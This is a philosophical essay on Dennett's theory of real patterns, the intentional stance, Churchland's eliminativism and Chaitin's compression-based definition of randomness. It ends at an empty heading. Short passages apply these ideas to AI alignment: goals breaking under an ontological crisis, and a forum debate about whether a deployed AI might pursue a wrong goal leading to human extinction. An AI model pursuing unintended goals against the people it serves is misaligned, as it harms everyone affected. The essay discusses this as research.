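# Dennett's real patterns and the survival of folk concepts under scientific description

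## Why science seems to leave no room for beliefs, selves and values

A folk concept is an everyday concept, such as belief, person or kindness. Sciences often describe the same things in other terms, and philosophers disagree about what then becomes of the folk concept. It may survive with a scientific account behind it, as the concept of water did when chemists found that water is H2O, or scientists may drop it because nothing in the new science corresponds to it. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different outcome for beliefs and desires. He argued that they are real because they are patterns. Describing what people do in terms of beliefs is far shorter than describing it in terms of physics, and it still predicts their behaviour well. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, applies the idea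 to selves and ordinary physical objects, and names tigers and democracies as further candidates.

The difficulty Dennett was answering arises even in a small event. A man looks at the sky and picks up an umbrella. His wife explains that he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A physiologist could in principle instead trace the light from the clouds to his retina, the signals from there through his brain, and the contraction of the muscles in his arm, without using the word "belief". If that account has no gaps, there seems to be nothing left for the belief to cause. The self raises a similar problem, since the physiologist mentions neurons but no further thing that owns them. The wife might also say that he ought to share the umbrella with a neighbour, but nothing in a list of masses, charges and positions corresponds to "ought".

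Some of these doubts are much older than neuroscience. In 1739, David Hume denied that a persisting subject lies behind a person's experiences. He was arguably an eliminativist about the self, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* defines the term. Eliminativists about a folk concept think that it refers to nothing and that people should drop it, as chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off.

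### Two images of one ice cube

Philosophers still discuss this conflict in terms that Wilfrid Sellars introduced in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962). His "manifest image" is the world in everyday terms, including persons, reasons and coloured objects, and his "scientific image" is the world as the theoretical sciences describe it. The two compete because each is meant to be a complete picture of human beings and their surroundings.

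Sellars's manifest and scientific images both include careful thinking. Someone who notices that litmus paper turns red in acid, checks it a hundred times and works out the statistics is still inside the manifest image. She leaves it when she explains the change by how the paper absorbs and emits electromagnetic radiation, because her explanation now relies on things that nobody can perceive. Postulating such things is the only kind of scientific reasoning that Sellars excludes from the manifest image. Its primary objects are persons. He describes an original stage at which people took everything to be a person of some sort, so they believed that a wind that blew down a house had either decided to do it or acted without thinking. Later generations gradually stopped thinking of winds, rivers and stones as persons, but continued to think of one another that way.

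Sellars uses a pink ice cube to show how the two images conflict. In the manifest image, the cube is pink throughout, so every region is pink however finely one divides it. In the scientific image, it is a system of imperceptible particles, none of which has any colour. A whole can have a property that its parts lack. No piece of a ladder is a ladder, but being a ladder just consists in some pieces of wood having certain shapes and standing in certain relations. Pink does not seem to consist in anything like that. Sellars proposes the principle that if an object is strictly a system of smaller objects, every property it has must consist in the properties of those parts and the relations between them. Given this principle, colourless particles cannot add up to an unbroken expanse of pink, so the cube of everyday experience cannot simply be the particles. Sellars admits that the principle needs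 a defence and that he does not give one. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a philosopher who rejects the principle can still say that the cube is both pink throughout and a system of colourless particles.

Those who accept Sellars's argument must hold either that the pink cube exists and the particles are a calculating device, or that the particles exist and the pink cube is how they appear to people. Sellars chooses the particles. One objection is that people get through life very well by treating the world as full of coloured objects, which would be surprising if there were none. He answers that this picture is inadequate but that the scientific image can explain its success, because manifest objects and their scientific counterparts share enough structure. Dennett later argues that everyday things are real because of something very like this shared structure.

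Sellars did not conclude that science abolishes people. He finds thoughts easier to reconcile with science than colours. He holds that the concept of a thought specifies a role, which a brain process could turn out to fill, much as someone following a foreign chess game by telegraph knows the moves without knowing what the pieces look like. Persons are harder to reconcile because, he writes, to regard a creature as a person is to see oneself as bound to it by rights and duties, and no definition in scientific terms will reproduce that "ought". He calls the impossibility strictly logical, though he gives only clues to the proof. His remedy is to join the language of shared intentions to the scientific image without translating one into the other. He says that "man himself would not survive" to the extent that the manifest image does not, because human beings are the creatures who conceive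 of themselves through it.

### Churchland's case against belief

The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, was much less hopeful about thoughts. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, desiring and fearing, whose content takes a whole sentence to express, as when someone believes *that it will rain*. Churchland calls the everyday understanding of these states folk psychology. He argues from four premises that it is so badly wrong that a completed neuroscience will displace it, along with the states it describes, whereas other philosophers expected neuroscience to absorb it.

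Churchland begins with the premise that folk psychology is a theory. People explain and predict one another's behaviour, and explanation presupposes laws, if only rough ones. He writes some of them out. If someone fears that *p*, she desires that not-*p*. If she believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then barring confusion or distraction she believes that *q*. These laws rely on logical relations between the propositions that fill the slot in "believes that *p*", just as physical laws rely on arithmetical relations between the numbers that fill the slot in "has a mass of *n*". Sellars had earlier proposed that psychological concepts are like theoretical ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* lists this proposal among his main contributions.

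If Churchland is right that our everyday understanding of the mind is a theory, it could be false, however familiar it is. Introspection can't show that it is true, because on his view people use the theory's own terms to describe what they find when they look inward. They may be certain that they have beliefs and still be wrong, just as ancient observers were wrong to be certain that the sphere of the stars turned overhead each day.

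Churchland grants that ordinary people predict each other with remarkable success, but he argues that folk psychology sheds almost no light on mental illness, creative imagination, sleep, memory, perceptual illusions, or how people catch a fly ball on the run. It does worst on learning, which it treats as storing and manipulating beliefs. Yet infants and animals learn without language, and children have to learn to handle beliefs in the first place. A fair objection is that nobody ever invoked beliefs to explain sleep, and a tool should not be judged on a task it was never meant for. Churchland would reply that a theory of the mind that leaves so much of it unexplained is at best superficial.

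He adds that the theory has stagnated. People once explained most of nature by attributing attitudes to it, such as anger to the wind or generosity to the river. Over the last two or three thousand years, they have come to explain only human beings and the higher animals this way. Sellars described this history as the refinement of an image, but Churchland sees it as a retreat. He sees no progress even in explaining human conduct, since we are hardly better at doing so in these terms than Sophocles was.

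Churchland's third premise is that folk psychology fits poorly with neuroscience. Particle physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory, physiology and neuroscience are merging into one account of the human animal, and beliefs and desires have no place in it so far. He thinks neuroscientists are unlikely to find states that match them, given folk psychology's poor record, though he does not rule it out. He compares folk psychology to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

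The last premise is that if a theory fails, the entities it describes do not exist. When the old theory's categories map neatly onto those of its successor, scientists can identify the old entities with new ones and keep them. When the old categories cut across the new ones, scientists cannot do this. The alchemists explained the behaviour of metals by spirits that they named mercury and sulphur. Atomic chemistry sorts substances so differently that nothing in it could be those spirits, so chemists concluded that the spirits did not exist. The premise does not hold for every failed theory, however. Astronomers gave up the turning sphere of the heavens but kept the stars. The case against beliefs therefore depends largely on whether they are more like the alchemists' spirits or more like stars, and to answer that we have to determine whether the charge of poor fit is correct.

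Churchland concludes only that folk psychology is a "serious candidate for outright elimination", and he says that the facts so far support nothing stronger. In one scenario he sketches for its elimination, neuroscientists might find that the real states of the brain behave like solid figures in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws of their own. Any sentence that a person sincerely asserts would then be a one-dimensional projection of such a figure, like a shadow. The sentence would carry enough real information about the brain state for people without a better theory to keep using folk psychology, but none of the states that the laws govern would be beliefs.

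Churchland answers two existing objections to eliminativism. The first is that eliminativism refutes itself, since anyone who asserts it must believe it. Churchland replies that this objection assumes the theory in dispute. He compares it to the argument of a seventeenth-century vitalist, who holds that only vital spirit makes things alive and tells an opponent that, if there were no vital spirit, the opponent would be dead and his words mere noise.

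The other reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, no matter what it consists of. Beliefs would then belong to an abstract level of description that no discovery about neurons could undermine. Churchland objects that an alchemist could have defended spirits in the same way. If "ensouled by mercury" means only that a substance is disposed to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with others like it, no discovery in chemistry could show that the spirit doesn't exist. Phlogiston could be defended in the same way. This objection is probably the most useful part of the paper for judging later work, because Dennett also defends belief at a level above the neurons and so has to explain why his defence would not save phlogiston too.

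Churchland discusses values more briefly. He names Dennett among those who think folk psychology is safe because it describes how a rational creature ought to think, and not merely how people do think. Churchland answers that norms would outlast folk psychology but would have to be "reconstituted" in terms of a mature neuroscience. With that neuroscience, people might find better things to value in a mind than consistency among sentences. He does not discuss what would happen to values such as kindness or fairness.

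### The hope between realism and eliminativism

Realism about belief is the view that people have beliefs and that statements about what they believe can be literally true. In its most common form, it holds that a belief involves a representation in the mind that helps cause what the person does. Most philosophers of mind probably accept this form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006).

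Instrumentalism is the view that talk of beliefs is useful, especially for prediction, even though there is no definite or robust fact about what anyone believes. Hard instrumentalists deny that beliefs exist in any sense, while soft instrumentalists say they exist in the weaker sense that the equator does.

The encyclopedia classes Dennett as a soft instrumentalist, but he calls himself a mild realist and says that beliefs are as real as centres of gravity. Under either label, his position suggests that much more than belief might survive scientific description. It consists of five claims, and someone could accept the earlier ones but reject the later ones.

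1. *Folk concepts describe real patterns.* Anyone who explains conduct by reasons would like this to be true, whether a historian, a judge or a parent guessing what a child is up to. Without the predictive power of folk psychology, Dennett writes, "we could have no interpersonal projects or relations at all". Philosophers of mind have a narrower motive: they could keep beliefs without having to find a matching structure in the brain for each one.

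2. *A finer description does not abolish them.* This matters most to people who accept physics and neuroscience in full and want to go on speaking of beliefs and persons with a clear conscience. If the claim is false, folk concepts are only on loan until the neuroscientists finish. Philosophers of science have a stake too, because the kinds of thing that biologists and chemists study also sit above a finer physical description, and Gładziejewski cites a good deal of work that uses real patterns to relate the sciences to one another.

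3. *Values are patterns of this kind.* Some moral philosophers hold that people can be right or wrong about what is kind or fair, but do not want to add anything to the world that a scientist could not accept. For them the claim would be very welcome. It is also a further step, which defenders of real patterns do not always take: Gładziejewski counts moral and social rules as part of the manifest image, then sets them aside and deals only with what exists.

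4. *A capable AI would form the same concepts.* Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have a practical reason to want this. If a system already has its own concept of a person or of harm, they can try to find it and state the system's goals in terms of it; otherwise they must first translate human concepts into foreign ones. The broader conjecture, that a wide range of minds will settle on largely the same high-level concepts, goes by the name of the natural abstraction hypothesis. It does not follow from the mere existence of the patterns. Churchland imagines a Martian, with a psychology very unlike ours, who applies human folk psychology to human beings and gets it right. Dennett remarks that creatures with other senses or other interests might readily perceive patterns that we cannot.

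5. *Goals stated in these concepts would stay attached as the AI's model changes.* Suppose that designers give a long-running system the goal of keeping people safe, and that the system later works out a better model of the world with no item in it called a person. Its goal now refers to something that its model no longer contains, a situation known as an ontological crisis. The designers, and everyone who has to live alongside the system, would want the goal to carry over to whatever the new model has in place of persons. That asks for more than shared concepts, since a system can have an accurate concept of a person without caring what happens to one.

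## Predicting by attributing beliefs and desires

Dennett's argument for beliefs starts from a way of predicting behaviour that people use on one another all day, mostly without noticing. Dennett introduced it in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess-playing computer. In *True Believers* (1981), later a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he restated it and claimed that any system whose behaviour it reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

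### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose a woman playing chess against a computer wants to predict its reply to her next move. She could take what Dennett calls the physical stance, which means establishing the machine's exact physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the energy of her keystrokes through the circuits until the machine prints a reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many physical variables for anyone to do it. People reserve the physical stance for simpler things, such as a pot on a hot burner, and for breakdowns. For example, someone who doesn't understand programming can still predict that a flooded computer won't respond.

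The design stance is quicker. The player ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it will do what its designers built it to do. If she has the program, she can work out the reply by following its instructions by hand. People predict alarm clocks this way. They look at the alarm setting and expect the clock to ring then, without caring whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But to predict what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium, they have to go back to physics.

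By 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. A player could still ask which move would be best for the computer and expect it to make that one. This is the intentional stance. Say that she has left a knight where the computer can take it, but that taking it would cost the computer a rook a few moves later. She would then reason in four steps:

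1. She decides to treat the computer as a rational agent.
2. She works out what it ought to believe. It has information about the rules and the position of every piece, so it ought to believe that taking the knight will lose the rook.
3. She works out what it ought to want, which in chess is to checkmate her and, as a means to that, to keep its stronger pieces.
4. She predicts that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes. It will leave the knight alone.

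Her prediction can fail even if the computer doesn't malfunction, because it may be badly programmed or she may be too weak a player to find the best move. Often no single move stands out. But a typical position allows very many legal moves, and perhaps half a dozen have any merit, so she can still rule out most of them. The stance is similarly imprecise with people. Dennett admits that nobody can use it to predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though one might be very confident that a particular trader won't buy utilities today.

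When the system is a person, Dennett's rule for the second step is to attribute to her belief in all the truths that are relevant to her interests and that her experience has made available to her. Dennett doesn't know the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers in the room he is in because it doesn't interest him, although he could easily count them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool still correctly believes that he is in a bar and that the stool is less than a yard away. The third step is to attribute the desires that nearly everyone has, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then to add desires for whatever the person thinks will help her satisfy them.

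These predictions depend mostly on the assumption of rationality in the first step. If a mouse sees a cat by one hole and cheese by another, anyone can predict which way it will go. Dennett points out that this prediction assumes the mouse will put its beliefs together. If the mouse could believe that there was a cat on the left, and that it had better not go left if there was, and still go left, then knowing its beliefs would be useless for predicting what it would do. Dennett also predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The same would hold for any Martians we could talk to, because the prediction relies on the right answer and not on how human brains work.

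For this reason, Dennett does not offer the intentional stance as an explanation of intelligence. He compares any theory that refers to signals or messages in the brain to a borrower, because it assumes something intelligent enough to read them. The theorist must eventually explain how mechanisms with no intelligence of their own do the reading. Churchland's complaint that folk psychology fails to explain learning is therefore a weaker objection to Dennett than to someone who treats folk psychology as a complete theory of the mind.

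### Thermostats and lecterns

The same steps work on a thermostat. It ought to believe that the room is too cold and want it to be warmer, so it will turn on the boiler. Dennett is willing, partly as a joke, to grant it about half a dozen beliefs. But the steps also seem to work on the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put.

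Dennett rules out the lectern because the intentional stance does not help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit. The thermostat does behave as the stance predicts, but an engineer can understand it without mentioning beliefs. With the chess computer, and even more with people, the stance is often the only practical way to predict behavior.

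This way of drawing the line makes belief seem to depend on who is making the prediction, since a sufficiently clever engineer might not need the stance for the chess computer either. In 1971, Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later, he discouraged that reading, saying that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

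He also separates simple systems from complex ones by how closely they are tied to their surroundings. Someone could disconnect the thermostat from the boiler and use it to control the water level in a tank without changing anything inside it, so its state is hardly a belief about heat. Dennett imagines adding to it piece by piece. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the same machinery could do fewer other jobs. When we can no longer think of any, we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room, although there is no particular point at which it becomes a believer.

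By this measure, the chess computer is probably somewhere in the middle. Its workings are too intricate to control a water tank, but it would play equally well if its pieces stood for regiments in a war game with rules of the same form. Dennett calls its rationality "pinched and artificial".

Dennett might use his lectern example to answer Churchland's comparison with an alchemist who saves his spirits by defining them as dispositions. An alchemist who attributes such a spirit learns nothing beyond the dispositions he has already listed. By contrast, a woman who learns that her neighbour believes his bank is about to fail can predict that he will withdraw his savings and perhaps warn his sister, though neither act is part of any definition. Phlogiston is harder to dismiss in this way, because the chemists who believed in it got some predictions right. Dennett therefore has to say how much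 predictive success is enough, and the intentional stance alone doesn't settle that.

### What the Martians would miss

Dennett reports an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that some Martians are so intelligent that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see clouds of particles where we see brokers and bids, and they calculate days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that records the Dow Jones average. They can predict us without attributing beliefs to us. So we seem to be believers only to observers who share our limitations.

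Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. If they watched a stockbroker phone in an order for 500 General Motors shares, they could predict exactly how his fingers would move on the dial and how his vocal cords would vibrate. But countless other motions, including those of other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see that, they have overlooked a real pattern. Dennett compares them to someone who has studied one spark plug in detail without realising that other devices would work equally well in the same socket.

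Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. She is pleased that the caller will be home within the hour, hears that he is bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same thing, but he has to calculate every interaction along the way, such as the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles away. To him, the Earthling's success looks like magic. An Oxford listener objected that a Martian who included the Earthling in his calculations would have foreseen the Earthling's prediction. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that the Earthling could get it right with so little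 information.

These examples show that the pattern exists. Whether a different broker could have placed the same order is a fact about the market, and it would remain a fact even if everyone had unlimited powers of calculation. A Martian could find the pattern by calculating what would have followed from a million alternative movements and seeing that all the ones we call orders for 500 shares led to much the same result. But the examples do not show that he needs the pattern, since he had already predicted the actual movements perfectly. Only limited predictors need it, though every real predictor is limited to some extent. They need it because it lets them predict a great deal from very little information, an advantage that Dennett later analysed as compression.

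The stockbroker example also proves less about belief than it seems to. Many devices can serve as a spark plug, but nobody needs to attribute beliefs to an engine. To defend beliefs in particular, Dennett needs cases in which what people do depends on what they believe. He says society has many such "pivot points", and his 1971 paper gives simpler examples. They are aimed at the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who looked for laws connecting stimuli directly to responses. Suppose someone trains a mouse to take four steps and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the law concerned bodily motions, the mouse would take four steps and jab at the air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food and believes the bar will deliver it expects a fifth step.

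Skinner could say instead that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, getting the bar down. Dennett replies with the example of a man trained to press the button under the longer of two drawings. If the man then sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, he will choose the line that *looks* longer. His belief about the lines' lengths predicts his choice better than their actual lengths do.

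Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, accepts Dennett's answer to Nozick but thinks he needs a second argument. A physicalist could agree that the patterns are objective and add that what really exists are the particles that conform to them. Maraguat thinks Dennett should therefore also argue that physical patterns are no more objective than intentional ones. Oxidation, for instance, is a pattern in the same sense as the stockbroker's order, because many details of what the atoms do could have varied without affecting it. This argument works well for chemistry, but it is less clear that it works for the motion of a single particle, which does not seem to group together many alternatives. However, Dennett needs it only if he wants beliefs to be as real as particles, and as a mild realist he compares beliefs to centres of gravity.

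Dennett admits that his story has a flaw. The Martian makes a bet with the Earthling and tries to win it, so he is already treating the Earthling as someone with beliefs and desires. Dennett could remove the flaw by having the Earthling disguise himself as a Martian, but he thinks the flaw shows that beings who observe, theorise and communicate have to take the intentional stance toward themselves and toward anyone they want to learn from. The Martians must therefore have the concept of belief, though they might fail to apply it to us. This conclusion depends on their having a social life like the one Dennett imagines, and a solitary calculator might lack the concept.

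### People who reason badly

Unlike people, an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, written in the early 1980s, argues that if we replaced the everyday concept of belief with Dennett's, we could no longer describe ordinary errors. Suppose an astronaut sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made a mistake in a calculation, or forgotten to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations make sense, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent.

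Dennett said in 1971 that when a prediction fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information or had other goals, and only later doubt their rationality. Stich thinks this is plainly wrong. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at arithmetic, rather than that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat.

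Mistakes of this kind also affect whether we blame people. Stich describes Oscar, a safety engineer who failed to stop an operation that caused an explosion. His data logically implied that the operation was dangerous, but nobody could have known that until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. An ideal reasoner would have seen the danger, but it would be absurd to blame Oscar for not being one.

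A defender of Dennett could argue that natural selection has made people nearly rational, since creatures with mostly false beliefs would die out. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then believes all similar food is poisonous will have many false beliefs, but may live longer because of them.

A better defence is to start with the ideal of rationality and then correct it. Dennett had already described how this might work. If a creature draws a certain kind of inference about some subjects but not others, we can replace the general rule we attribute to it with a narrower rule for each subject. He warned that as the corrections accumulate, prediction becomes increasingly cumbersome, until we are predicting from the design stance. He was also reluctant to build a permitted amount of error into the theory of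 belief, and compared doing so to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves. He later granted that people learn many generalisations about one another's lapses, but insisted that these rest on an underlying norm of rationality.

Stich would drop the norm. He thinks we attribute beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves, which explains why we easily understand familiar mistakes but doubt that someone who makes bizarre ones has beliefs at all. He is probably right about what we do, but his conclusion that the boy is bad at sums still assumes that the boy knows what a quarter is and wants to give the right change. We can recognise the mistake only because so much else about the boy makes sense. The pattern therefore survives the objection, though it is a pattern of roughly rational behaviour with characteristically human lapses. The objection is stronger against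 Dennett's claim that the stance would work equally well on Martians. If we measure others against ourselves, we should be less confident about creatures who make different mistakes.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Dennett concedes in a reply to Stich that some discoveries could shake our confidence that people are believers, such as the discovery that some people were organic puppets controlled remotely from Mars. Stich points out that Dennett is not entitled to this concession. We could predict the puppets' behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we predict anyone else's, so if the puppets are not believers, being a believer must depend on something besides behaviour.

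Block made a general argument of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published in the same year as *True Believers*. He argued against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to say which is which. Because people are easy to fool, he first strengthened the test to require that a machine be able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. Joseph Weizenbaum's program, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when he thought of his father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately, although a judge who set out to test the program would soon have caught it.

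Block argued that a machine could meet even this standard without any intelligence. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing, so programmers could in principle store every one in which one party replies sensibly throughout. Whenever the judge typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with exactly what the two of them had typed so far, and print the next line. It would reply sensibly for the whole hour just by searching a list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He did not require the process to resemble ours, and held that Martians who could trade and write journal articles with us would be intelligent even if their psychology worked quite differently.

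*True Believers* contains material for an answer to Block, though Dennett does not direct it at him. Dennett observes that giving a system ten percent more inputs or words to recognise tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Block's list shows how fast this happens, since it would have to cover 10<sup>60</sup> conversations if the judge had only a thousand things to say at each of twenty turns. That is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. The brain is small and fast, so it must generate its responses in a more efficient way, and so must any real machine that converses as well as a person. Reliable success with the intentional stance is therefore good evidence that a system has a rich internal organisation.

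This is enough if Dennett wants a test for believers that works in the actual world. It does not refute Block, whose machine is a counterexample to a definition and so only has to be conceivable. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holds that the right relation between inputs and outputs is enough for a mind, whatever internal structure supports it. Those who find Pelczar's view implausible can still say that the machine's replies contain a real pattern, but attribute the beliefs behind it to the people who compiled the list.

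### Predicting behaviour that nobody has seen

Researchers who study AI risk often ask whether future AI systems will be agents. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, jbkjr (2021) recommends asking instead how well the intentional stance would predict a given system's behavior, given the information we have.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, mostly agreed in a comment but thought that the post understated how insufficient the intentional stance is for alignment. People who argue that AI poses a risk typically predict that a system will do something new once deployed, leading to human extinction, and they usually explain this by saying that it will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if "pursuing a goal" only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, Shah asks why we should expect the stance to keep working. It may have worked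 in every situation so far, but none of those involved human extinction. He thinks the argument needs other support, such as details of the system's inner workings, extrapolation from empirical trends, or an analysis of which solutions its training tends to favour.

In *True Believers*, Dennett distinguishes an easy and a hard answer to the question of why the intentional stance works on people. The easy answer is that evolution designed us to be rational. The hard answer would describe how the machinery in our heads achieves this, and he says nobody can give it yet. Shah is in effect asking for the hard answer about AI systems. They have an easy answer too, since developers train them to succeed at tasks, but we can infer little from it about how they will behave in situations very different from those in training.

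jbkjr replied that we could require an intentional model of a system to predict correctly in new situations as well. To build such a model, we would have to reflect the causes of the system's behaviour as closely as possible, and so make further assumptions about its architecture and training. In jbkjr's view, these assumptions add to the intentional stance without replacing it as an account of what we mean by an agent. Shah agreed with all of this.

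## What makes a pattern real

The intentional stance can work better or worse, and Dennett did not say in his early papers how well it must work before we should call the beliefs it attributes real. *Real Patterns* gives his answer, which applies to patterns of every kind. We can always send someone data as a bit map, which lists every item. Dennett holds that the data contain a real pattern if the receiver could also recover them from a shorter description. He tries this test on rows of printed dots and on a simple computer simulation before he applies it to minds.

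### Randomness as the lack of a shorter description

The test comes from a definition of randomness. *Randomness and Mathematical Proof* (Chaitin, 1975) compares two series of twenty binary digits. The first is 01010101010101010101, and the second, 01101100110111100010, came from tossing a coin. A fair coin is equally likely to produce either one, since each of the million or so possible series has the same chance. Being produced by a coin therefore doesn't make a series random, and the difference between the two must lie in the digits themselves.

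A computer can produce the first series if told to print 01 ten times, and an instruction to print 01 a million times would be hardly any longer. The shortest instruction for the second series seems to be one that contains all twenty digits. Chaitin defines a series as random if the smallest program that can produce it has about as many bits as the series itself. A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely things, so a binary digit carries one bit.

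The length of a program depends partly on the computer language. Chaitin answers that a programmer can always add instructions for translating one language into another, much as someone could send a French reader an English text with an English course at the front. These instructions have a fixed length, so they matter less as the series being described gets longer, though they can matter a good deal when it is short.

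Very few series have a pattern in this sense, which is why finding one is significant. Chaitin calculates that only about one series in a thousand can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long series and each program produces at most one series. He also shows that randomness is usually impossible to prove. Producing one shorter program proves that a series has a pattern, but proving that it has none would require ruling out every shorter program, and any given system of axioms can do this only for series up to a certain complexity. People who search a long series and find no pattern therefore can't be sure that they haven't missed one.

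So far this concerns only the description of existing data, whereas the intentional stance is meant to predict. Chaitin connects description to prediction through Ray Solomonoff's model of science, in which a scientist's observations form a series of binary digits and a theory is a program that prints the series and then continues it. Several programs may fit the same observations but continue them differently, and the scientist should then choose the shortest. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, but it does not guarantee that the series will continue as the shortest program predicts.

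### Six frames of dots

Dennett had a computer print six small pictures, which he calls frames and labels A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, the program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, so that five black squares appear across the frame. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. The program also adds varying amounts of noise to the frames. Bedau and Humphreys (2008), whose anthology *Emergence* reprints Dennett's paper, give the noise as 25% in frames A and C, 10% in B, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F.

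These figures must be the share of dots that come out the wrong colour. At 50%, a dot is as likely to be wrong as right, which explains why frame F looks like pure noise. If the program had instead replaced half the dots with random ones, about half of the replacements would have been right by chance and the squares would still be visible.

Dennett thinks the phrase "indiscernible pattern" comes close to contradicting itself, because a pattern is by definition something an observer could in principle recognise. This counts against saying that bar code is present but indiscernible in F. The same program made all six frames, but Dennett, like Chaitin, judges the data rather than their origin.

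The bit map of any frame takes 900 bits, one for each dot. For frame D, Dennett suggests a shorter message, which states the bar code and then lists the exceptions (dots 57, 88 and so on). He says that the messages for the other frames will be proportionally longer because they have more exceptions, but he does not work out how long. Naming one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, since ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 things. The nine exceptions in frame D therefore take about 90 bits, far fewer than the bit map. But the ninety exceptions in frame B take about 900 bits, as many as the bit map, and frames A, C and E need far more. Listing exceptions saves space only when the noise is below roughly 10%.

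The sender can do better by going through the dots in order and reporting whether each one matches the bar code. At one bit per dot, this would take 900 bits. But at 25% noise, matches are three times as common as mismatches, so she can save space by using short codes for common reports. For example, she could take the dots in pairs and send 0 when both match, 10 when only the second differs, 110 when only the first differs, and 111 when both differ. In a typical run of sixteen pairs, both dots match in nine, only the second differs in three, only the first differs in three, and both differ in one. The reports on these 32 dots take 27 bits, so the whole frame takes about 759.

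Codes for longer groups of dots can save a little more, but there is a limit. If a share *p* of the dots is wrong and the errors follow no pattern of their own, even an ideal code needs −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits per dot on average. At 25% noise this comes to 0.811 bits per dot, or 730 for the frame. Chaitin gives nearly the same figure for a series in which one digit is three times as common as the other, namely four-fifths of its length. The same calculation for all six frames gives:

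| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list the exceptions | Bits with an ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Both columns leave out the bits needed to state the bar code itself. Frames A and C therefore pass the test, but only with a better code than the list of exceptions Dennett describes. This does not damage his argument, because he says the frames can be described in other ways and any improvement on the bit map will do. His remark that frame F's description will be trivially longer than the bit map also fits the ideal code better, since a list of 450 exceptions would be five times as long as the bit map.

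In frame E, an ideal code saves only 77 bits, so the description of the bar code has to take fewer bits than that. If the sender and receiver already have a language for describing stripes, the sender might need to give only the number of rows, the length of a row and the width of a stripe, which would take about thirty bits. If she first had to explain what a stripe is, she might need more than 77, and frame E would fail the test. With 9,000 dots and the same noise, she would save about 770 bits, while the description would hardly grow. A very noisy pattern can therefore pass the test easily in a large body of data and fail it in a small sample.

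Ordinary compression software gives similar results. Geometry Matters describes a test in which the philosopher Tyler Millhouse compressed six checkerboard images with increasing amounts of noise. Each image was 65 KB before compression, and the compressed sizes were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB. These results support the view that having a pattern is a matter of degree, although Dennett's test counts a pattern as real only if the data can be described in less space than the bit map takes.

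Dennett says that a sender who names frames must use a general system that could transmit any frame. She therefore can't cheat by naming a frame F and transmitting only that letter instead of 900 bits. There are 2<sup>900</sup> possible frames of 900 dots, so the longest names in a general system would be as long as the bit map.

### Patterns that nobody notices

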